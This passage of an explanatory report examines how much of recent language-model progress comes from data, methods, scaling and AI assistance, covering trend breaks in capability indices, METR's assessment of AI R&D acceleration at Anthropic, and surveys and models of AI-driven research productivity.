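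Patel and Han describe the two sources as mostly independent, because adding an effect for the recipe and an effect for the data explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But if the efficiency gains were independent, 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from the recipe would multiply to 44-fold, and they measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The 2025 recipe therefore adds a factor of only about 1.25 once a model has the 2025 data. One possible reason is that better data lets a model reach the target score with much less compute, and newer recipes have less of an advantage at that smaller scale.

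The experiment does not contradict Gundlach and colleagues' results. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they leave out the largest discovery in the earlier study. The two teams also measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed collection of text, and training on exam-style questions does little to help a model predict ordinary web pages. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate is also based on predicting text, so better data is a weak explanation for that figure but a strong one for recent benchmark gains. Epoch AI's review adds that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which would be hard to explain with scale-dependent methods.

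The value of better data may depend on scale. Removing poor text helps a small model a lot because its capacity is limited. A large model can absorb more text of mixed quality, and strict filtering would make it reread a smaller collection many times. Forethought cites a study that found filtering becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han also think their measure undervalues model research, much of which keeps very large training runs from failing. Such work may save no compute in a small experiment, but developers could not scale up without it.

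Much of the data progress that Patel and Han measured counts as discovery, because their datasets come largely from the same archive of web pages and differ in how well their creators extracted and filtered the text. The expert-written answers that Millidge emphasises are more like scaling, because a company has to pay for new answers in each subject, though the money goes to experts instead of chips.

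### A breakdown of the gains since 2018

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes combines these explanations in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026. He divides progress into five parts:

- **Core learning methods.** Apart from the transformer itself, he thinks that better architectures, optimizers and similar changes have made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year.
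- **Longer inputs.** New forms of attention let models handle much longer texts without running out of memory. He considers this very important but cannot put a number on it.
- **Engineering for particular hardware.** These savings can be large, but they have a ceiling, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip.
- **Data.** This covers expert-written and synthetic text, as well as distillation from larger models.
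- **New kinds of training and use.** Reinforcement learning, long reasoning and the use of tools let models do new things, and a compute multiplier does not describe them well.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, core methods 5, engineering 2.5 and better data 8, which multiply to 600. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, and better data accounts for 45% of it on a logarithmic scale.

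This shows his account is possible, but it is weak evidence for the individual numbers. Byrnes chose the four factors to fit the total, and many other combinations would fit equally well. He also says he has no experience training language models. Still, his estimate that data contributed more than core methods agrees with Patel and Han's experiment, which came out seven months later.

Progress in Byrnes's third category can be counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, but the larger network is harder to coordinate, so the share of its computing capacity that it uses falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%. They might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who estimates training compute from the number of chips and a normal rate of use has already included it. Multiplying that estimate by 1.5 would overstate effective compute by 50%. Byrnes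 suspects that Dario Amodei's estimate of fourfold progress a year includes some of this double-counting.

### The correction to estimates of *r*

If past efficiency gains depended on rising compute, they are a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Scale-dependence therefore inflates estimates of *r*, the returns to software research. On the first preprint's figures, holding compute at 10^18 FLOP reduces the efficiency gain from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, which roughly halves its logarithm. An estimate of *r* based on that whole period would also halve.

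Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the bias exists but argues it is small in the estimates that matter most. He thinks AI companies probably compare their newest methods with those from a few months or a year earlier. Both sets include the transformer, so its growing advantage over the LSTM cancels out. The only remaining distortion comes from methods the company introduced in that interval.

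He illustrates this with invented figures. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and its successor with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the usual calculation gives a gain of 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or 3.3. To remove the effect of extra compute, the company should instead train a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5.

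Because *r* depends on the logarithm of the gain, this correction lowers *r* by about 24%, which could change the conclusion about whether progress accelerates. If research input triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, *r* falls from 1.10 to 0.83, below the threshold of 1.

More frequent comparisons shrink the correction. If the company in Davidson's example made a comparison every three months, compute would grow only 1.3-fold between models, and each set of new methods would contain fewer scale-dependent changes. If those changes arrived evenly over the year, the correction to *r* would be about 7%, and an *r* of 1.10 would become roughly 1.02.

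Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and he calls on them to publish the data needed for the second calculation. Those data would show how well new methods work on an older computing budget, but not whether researchers could have found them on that budget, since some may have looked worthwhile only in larger experiments.

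## Breaks in the capability trend

To see whether the leading companies have recently sped up, researchers plot the best test scores against time and look for changes in the trend. Experiments on small models cannot show this. The trend can jump, when one model scores far above it and later models improve from there at the old pace, or bend, when the pace itself changes. One decisive discovery could cause a jump, but a bend needs a cause that keeps acting for months or years.

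### Jumps in other technologies

The research group AI Impacts (2015) looked for jumps in the history of other technologies to get a baseline for AI. It compared each jump with the progress expected from the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 trends. Ten events each brought more progress at once than another century on the earlier trend would have. One was the first nuclear weapons, Christiano's main exception to gradual progress.

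This count probably overstates how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose trends that it thought might contain large ones. It therefore treats the result as a loose upper bound. If the average trend covered 100 years (an assumption for illustration), ten jumps would mean an average of one per trend every 370 years.

No jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index has come close to a century of progress at once. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before 2024, so a jump that large would be about 800 points. GPT-4 and the strongest public models of late 2026 are about 48 points apart. AI Impacts' count is less useful for judging bends in the trend, which are the main changes in AI's recent record.

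### The bend of 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though the earliest scores are very uncertain. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the April bend. The April date may be too early because Epoch AI fitted a single line that can bend but not jump. If scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, such a line would have to steepen before the jump to reach the higher scores after it. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted one line to the best reasoning models and another to the best non-reasoning models. The first rises by 14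 points a year and the second by 6. Fitting the same two lines to Epoch AI's published scores puts the reasoning line between 4 and 5 points above the other in September 2024. The lines meet in February 2024 if they are extended backwards.

On this reading, the slope of the trend changed in 2024, and there was also a small jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight possible curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to earlier data on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted scores over the following six months. On three measures (Epoch AI's own index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted scores best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep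 accelerating predicted them almost as well, so the data don't show whether the new pace is steady.

The fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of task, although it had only about a year of earlier scores to compare. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. This suggests that the acceleration came more from reinforcement learning than from a general improvement in research.

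Faster growth in training compute is unlikely to explain the bend. At Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, another 7 points a year would require compute to grow about 15-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers were also scaling up reinforcement learning, and their models were using more compute to answer each question. Epoch AI notes that these changes came within a few months of each other, so the trend cannot show how much each contributed.

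The size of a bend also depends on the index's scale, which comes from a statistical model. Another model could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, turning a gradually accelerating curve into a straight line. Smooth rescaling cannot remove a sharp corner, however, because it multiplies the slopes just before and just after the corner by the same factor. A sudden bend is therefore better evidence that the trend really changed than a gradual bend of the same size.

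### The flagship models of late 2026

Until mid-2026, the frontier stayed close to the 14-point trend, and Claude Fable 5, the top model in June, was within a point of it. Extending the trend to early November gives a score of about 168. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. Six days later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2.

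Models from two rival companies were therefore about 6 points above the trend line, or five months ahead of it. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the top models earlier in the year extended about 3 points in each direction, so measurement error probably does not explain the whole gap. Two models released within days of each other are too little evidence to tell whether the frontier has made a one-time jump or its rate of improvement has changed again. The two models' scores were tied, but they differed in practical ability. When Epoch AI graded them by hand on tasks from its own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 percentage points less than Fable 5.2.

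### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public scores leave out models that companies have built but not released. METR gained access to Anthropic's unreleased models for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of what it received. The list includes benchmark scores for internal models, training compute in different areas, records of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

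METR measured Anthropic's progress with the AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this and on evidence it could not publish, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Most of the comparison period falls after the 2024 bend, so this acceleration comes on top of the earlier one.

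The unreleased models affect the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. thezvi points out that without the internal scores, one could still argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise kept its old pace.

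An estimate based on so few models can change a lot depending on the turning point chosen. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it calculated that its progress had sped up 1.86-fold if the turning point was Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold if it was the next model. METR tested its own result by changing the statistical method, the set of benchmarks and the models included. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version still showed progress at about twice the old pace.

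METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute kept growing and presumably kept adding to capability, but its growth did not speed up enough to explain the change. Based on the table in the next part, Anthropic's models have gained about 11 more points a year on Epoch AI's index since August 2025 than before. By Cunningham and colleagues' figure, compute would have had to grow about 27-fold a year, instead of fivefold, to produce that increase alone.

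METR's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez says a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but in METR's view none of them explains why it has lasted. The acceleration also began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which is consistent with AI use being a cause.

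The 80% refers to the increase in Anthropic's speed, not to all of its progress. If the company is moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would be multiplying its speed by about 1.7.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated in spring 2026 that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, because research also depends on compute and other inputs. If the same relationship holds at higher levels, AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers almost four times as productive to account for METR's estimate. Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

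Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Even with the full data, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

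The estimate could be too high because the AECI favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and progress speeds up further. METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of these limits changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in the conclusion.

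Whether the acceleration is slightly below or slightly above 2 has practical consequences for Anthropic, because its safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one. Its August risk report put the acceleration below that threshold. Rodriguez says that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold. The AECI data alone could not show whether the company was above or below 2, because the interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

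### A large training run or a late start

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose argument Rodriguez recounts, interprets the published scores differently. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off improvement. After allowing for this, he finds that the trend is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend, and one unusually large training run could plausibly explain a jump of that size. A run with 2.4 times the compute expected at that date would be enough by Cunningham and colleagues' figure, if the AECI responds to compute as Epoch AI's index does. Todd noted that Mythos cost users about five times as much as the previous model, which suggests a model about five times larger. METR's finding about compute does not rule this out, because one run can arrive early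 even if compute grows at a normal rate on average. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, was only about 1 point above the old trend.

Rodriguez reports a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who points out that the test scores were the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. Ord's reading would also make AI's role easier to believe. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Todd's relationship implies that researchers need to be only about twice as productive.

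In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed instead that each company has sped up once, at a different date. On this view, the bend in Anthropic's trend may reflect its move to large-scale reinforcement learning, which other developers had already made.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. The table gives each company's average gain in points per year between strong models, with dates matched as closely as the releases allow. The last column uses a score of 174 for both companies' November models.

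| | 2023 to early 2024 | Early 2024 to August 2025 | August 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 17 | 19 |
| Anthropic | 11 | 13 | 23 |

OpenAI's one large change in trend came in 2024 and Anthropic's came in 2025, as nostalgebraist's reading predicts. Both companies averaged about 18 points a year from early 2024 to November 2026, but in August 2025 Anthropic's best model was almost 6 points behind OpenAI's. Much of Anthropic's acceleration could therefore come from falling behind and then catching up.

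The pattern is sensitive, however, to which model starts the last period. GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, scored barely higher than GPT-5 had in August. If the last period starts with GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's rates become 15 and 21 points a year, which looks like a second, smaller acceleration. Rodriguez also mentions that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

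METR's evidence on compute does not rule out a late start, because developers can move compute from one kind of training to another. Suppose a company's total training compute grows fourfold a year, and over 18 months it raises the share spent on reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%. Total compute grows eightfold, on trend, but compute for reinforcement learning grows 400-fold. Capability could rise unusually fast until the share stops increasing. After that, compute for reinforcement learning could grow only about as fast as total compute.

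*METR Time Horizons* makes a similar argument about the faster growth of 2024 and 2025, and estimates that reinforcement learning probably could not keep scaling at that pace for much more than another year. A temporary acceleration would still leave a lasting gain. If the time horizon doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, AI could do tasks about ten times as long as it otherwise could.

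The most direct way to distinguish a late start from AI assistance would be to look at how much compute Anthropic used for reinforcement learning each month. If that compute use levelled off while capability kept growing at the new pace, a late start would no longer explain the growth. Data on progress in pretraining efficiency would also help, because AI assistants should speed up that research too, whereas a shift towards reinforcement learning would not. METR saw both kinds of data, but they were not made public.

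Anthropic could also apply its 2025 reinforcement learning methods at the scale it uses in 2026 and compare the result with its current models. If the old methods produced most of the improvement, scaling would explain most of it. If they fell far short, Anthropic would still need to find out how many of the newer methods its researchers could have developed without AI.

### Google DeepMind's steadier trend

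If AI assistance had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, other companies with comparable models should see some of the same effect. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its index of 92 tests was rising by 0.118 points a month, up from 0.091. This 30% increase is not statistically significant.

The result does not rule out an acceleration, because the test cannot distinguish a 30% increase from chance, and 30% is the lower end of METR's range for Anthropic. Still, Google DeepMind's best estimate is far below a doubling.

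Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above trend. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment. However, in an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

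The two accounts could both be true if improvements are getting harder to find and a company needs growing help from AI just to keep its old pace. AI could then be responsible for much of the progress without any bend in the trend. But an executive's remark in an interview is much weaker evidence than a measured index, and Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer results in mind.

Data on real work give another reason for caution. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* supports Naam's earlier doubts about benchmarks with newer internal records from OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizon predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not published comparable detail. His argument does not contradict METR's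 estimate for well-specified tasks, but it makes a similar acceleration on messier work less likely.

### What each explanation predicts

Discovery, scaling, catch-up and AI assistance can all steepen a capability trend, but each should leave different evidence. The table rates how well each explanation fits the two bends.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Frontier in 2024 | Anthropic since October 2025 |
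|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Sudden gains on tasks that suit the new method, with rivals following | Good | Fair |
| Scaling | Faster growth in compute, then a slowdown when it can no longer keep up | Fair | Fair for reinforcement learning, poor for total compute |
| Catch-up | A lagging company speeds up until it reaches the leader | Poor | Fair |
| AI assistance | A rising pace across many areas of research and at several companies | Poor | Fair to good |

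Discovery is the best-supported explanation for the 2024 break. The gains appeared with a new kind of model, were concentrated on tasks that suited its training, and spread to other developers within months. Scaling explains part of the break, because the method needed much more compute for reinforcement learning and for answering questions. Catch-up cannot explain why the leading score rose faster. AI assistance is an even less likely cause, since Todd estimates that it was adding only about 20% to the pace of progress as late as spring 2026.

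Todd's figure also limits how much AI assistance could have contributed at the start of Anthropic's acceleration. To reach METR's estimate by October 2026, AI's contribution would have had to rise from 1.2 times to about 1.7 times in roughly half a year. That is possible, because the models improved considerably in those months, but it would mean that some other cause produced most of the early acceleration and faded as AI's contribution grew, while the overall pace stayed near double. A late expansion of reinforcement learning would fit this pattern well.

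Catch-up becomes a weaker explanation over time, because by November 2026 Anthropic was level with OpenAI and above the industry's trend. If its pace now falls to that of its rivals, catch-up and a late start would explain more of its progress over the past year. If its pace stays high after reinforcement learning stops taking a growing share of compute, the case that AI assistance sped up its progress would be much stronger. A slowdown in 2027 would be harder to interpret, because it could come from Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run.

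The four explanations also overlap. When a researcher finds a better training method with Claude's help, both discovery and AI assistance have contributed. METR's 80% therefore does not show how much of the acceleration came from new methods, and the remaining 20% is not an estimate of discovery's share.

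## Surveys and company records of AI in research

When a researcher at Anthropic uses Claude to write the code for an experiment, AI is diffusing through the economy. If the experiment leads to a better training method, using Claude has also contributed to discovery. Nelson and Phelps's model leaves this effect out, and economists can model diffusion and discovery separately only if the effect is small. If AI tools make progress 1.05 times as fast, about 5% of each year's progress depends on them, and separate models are a good approximation. If the tools make progress 1.7 times as fast, as METR's assessment of Anthropic implies, about 41% of each year's progress depends on them.

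### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which lists more than sixty research tasks in six categories and rates the automation of each from 0 to 5. At level 0 AI plays no part in the task. At level 3 it can do large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5 it works without human involvement.

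Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic's own models produced most of the ratings by examining Slack messages and other internal records. If the models counted too much work as led by Claude, the 26% is too high. The rise since February is probably more reliable, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way.

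Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure speed. Suppose a team does 100 tasks, one of them led by AI, and then adds 34 minor tasks because AI can do them with little effort. AI now leads 26% of the tasks, but people still do the other 99 as before. Some of Claude's work at Anthropic is also additional to what people would have done. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how Claude made over 800 fixes in one month to reduce a class of errors. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, so nobody would have done it without Claude.

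### From lines of code to research speed

The same essay reports that Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

One reason is that researchers do more than write code. If coding takes half of their time, making it instant would at most double the speed of research, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

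The limit of two assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If so, useful code output could also at most double, because each new project would need its share of the other work. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that researchers can partly replace other work with code, or that much of the extra code contributes little to research.

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, assumed the first and estimated how much faster the research would be. His simplest model multiplies the two inputs:

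Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output *Y* rises by a factor of 8^*β*, where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If *β* is 0.5, research output rises about 2.8-fold.

He then varied *σ*, which measures how easily code can replace other work. The answer hardly changed.

| *σ* | Implied speed-up of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Research speed-up |
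|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift time from coding to other work as coding gets faster, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for output to rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their day on it and a smaller speed-up is enough. Kwa points out that the close agreement is partly a coincidence, because the increase is near e², or about 7.4.

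The result is much more sensitive to *β*. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable. The first formula gives 2 if coding took a third of researchers' time before AI, and 1.5 if it took a fifth.

Kwa's estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 when he assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold and lowers the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that extra lines explain much more of the increase, because Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the baseline in two quarters, when AI was already writing most of the code.

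His central estimate is that coding help alone speeds up research about 2.5-fold, though he notes that others at METR disagree. The model assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. They may instead write extra code because AI makes it easy or enjoyable. If AI's code were 1.5 times as long as it needed to be and half of it were useless, the real increase in code would be 2.7-fold and the research speed-up only 1.6-fold. Some of the merged code also presumably runs Anthropic's products and has little to do with finding new training methods.

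### What technical workers report

Surveys can cover all of a researcher's work, including the parts that produce no code, but respondents have to imagine how they would have managed without AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. It distinguished the speed of their work from its value. A researcher who uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten has done that task ten times as fast, but has barely advanced the research if the dashboard was hardly worth building.

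METR asked respondents about value in three ways. For example, it asked how long last month's work, or work of equal value, would have taken without AI, and how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need as a replacement. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median for speed was 3 times, which fits METR's expectation that people use AI for many low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

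Even the lower figures are doubtful for several reasons. METR recruited participants through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Participants who used AI more reported larger gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about its earlier research. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

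In the earlier research, a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether 16 open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Subtracting that gap of 40 percentage points from the survey's value figures would leave a gain of between zero and 60%. This is only a rough check, because AI has improved greatly since the trial and people may now judge its effects better. METR has since had difficulty running a new trial because developers are so reluctant to work without AI.

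Anthropic's staff gave higher figures. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The Indian Express reports that by October, users of the best internal model put the gain at about 12 times on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. Respondents put little effort into answering these later polls, and METR objects, according to Infobae, that an individual's gain is not the same as a company's. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a response to an earlier Anthropic risk report, also stresses that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

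### From faster researchers to faster progress

If a company's researchers work four times as fast, its models improve by less than four times as fast, because it still has the same number of chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) estimates how much faster the models would improve.

The estimate depends on what "four times as productive" means. AI could be as useful as having everyone work four times as fast, or as having four times as many employees. The second is worth much less. A third possibility is that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which could include many tasks that nobody would have bothered with. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the first meaning and assumes that

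speed of algorithmic research = (labour speed)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

If both inputs quadrupled, research would go four times as fast. If only labour does, it goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research then assumes that algorithms produce two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the other third, which researchers' speed does not affect. Overall progress becomes

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 times as fast.

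The table applies the same formula to the other estimates. It treats them all as increases in labour speed, which probably flatters the polls.

| Estimate | Labour speed-up | Algorithmic research | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of technical workers, lowest median for value | 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| Redwood Research's own guess for Anthropic, April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Survey of technical workers, highest median for value | 2 | 1.46 | 1.31 |
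| Kwa's central estimate from merged code | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| Anthropic staff poll, March 2026 | 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.92 | 2.95 |

Labour speed triples between the last two rows, but this raises overall progress by only about two-thirds. This is why staff could report a twelvefold gain while METR found the company was moving about twice as fast as before. Even so, the formula suggests that the estimates in the polls were much too high.

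The exponents in the formula are guesses. Redwood Research considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. A fourfold labour speed-up would make overall progress 2.1 times as fast with an exponent of 0.7, and 1.3 times as fast with 0.3. The formula also assumes that better thinking can partly make up for a shortage of experiments, and the data on compute bottlenecks neither confirm nor rule this out.

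The two-thirds to one-third split is also a weak point. If algorithms' share were one-third, a fourfold labour speed-up would raise overall progress by a factor of only 1.4. Neither share is well defined if the most valuable methods work mainly at large scale.

Anthropic stated that doubling overall progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the fourfold gain it had observed. Redwood Research's formula requires only a 5.3-fold labour speed-up, and the AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood reads it, requires about an eightfold one. Anthropic has not published the method behind its figure. The higher requirement would be reasonable if Anthropic thought its staff had greatly exaggerated the fourfold gain.

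OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. A team willing to lose 40% of its members values the agents about as much as having 1.67 times as many people. By Redwood Research's formula, losing 30% of compute slows algorithmic research by 15%, the same as losing tools that make everyone 1.34 times as fast. The two answers are compatible because extra people are worth less than extra speed. Both are far below what Anthropic's staff reported. However, the choices were hypothetical, and respondents may have assumed that they could still use older AI tools, in which case the answers understate the value of AI as a whole.

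### Agent use and new ideas

OpenAI also measures how much its agents work. In October, the median researcher's daily use reached $2,400 at list prices, up 62% in a month. Agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

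Progress has not risen in proportion to the extra work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 17% more than the industry trend of 14 points. Most of the extra work took place after May and its results may appear only in later models, so it is too early to conclude that it achieved little.

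Even if capability and agent use had risen together, this would not show that agents contributed to research, because researchers use agents more when the agents get better. Compute complicates the comparison further. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that this coincided with both wider use of Codex, the company's coding agent, and a larger supply of compute.

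On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated rate of success without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Some of the rise may be due to changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The success rate also varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

These tasks mostly involve carrying out research, but discovery also needs ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. Infobae reports that one researcher had the main idea, but that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea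 they named.

Anthropic has tested research judgement more directly. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and asked models to suggest the next step. A separate Claude model acted as judge and could see how each session turned out. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But Anthropic had selected these moments because the researcher's choice was poor. For 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

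In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the performance gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, so a discovery that agents make on small models may still need a great deal of compute before it improves frontier models.

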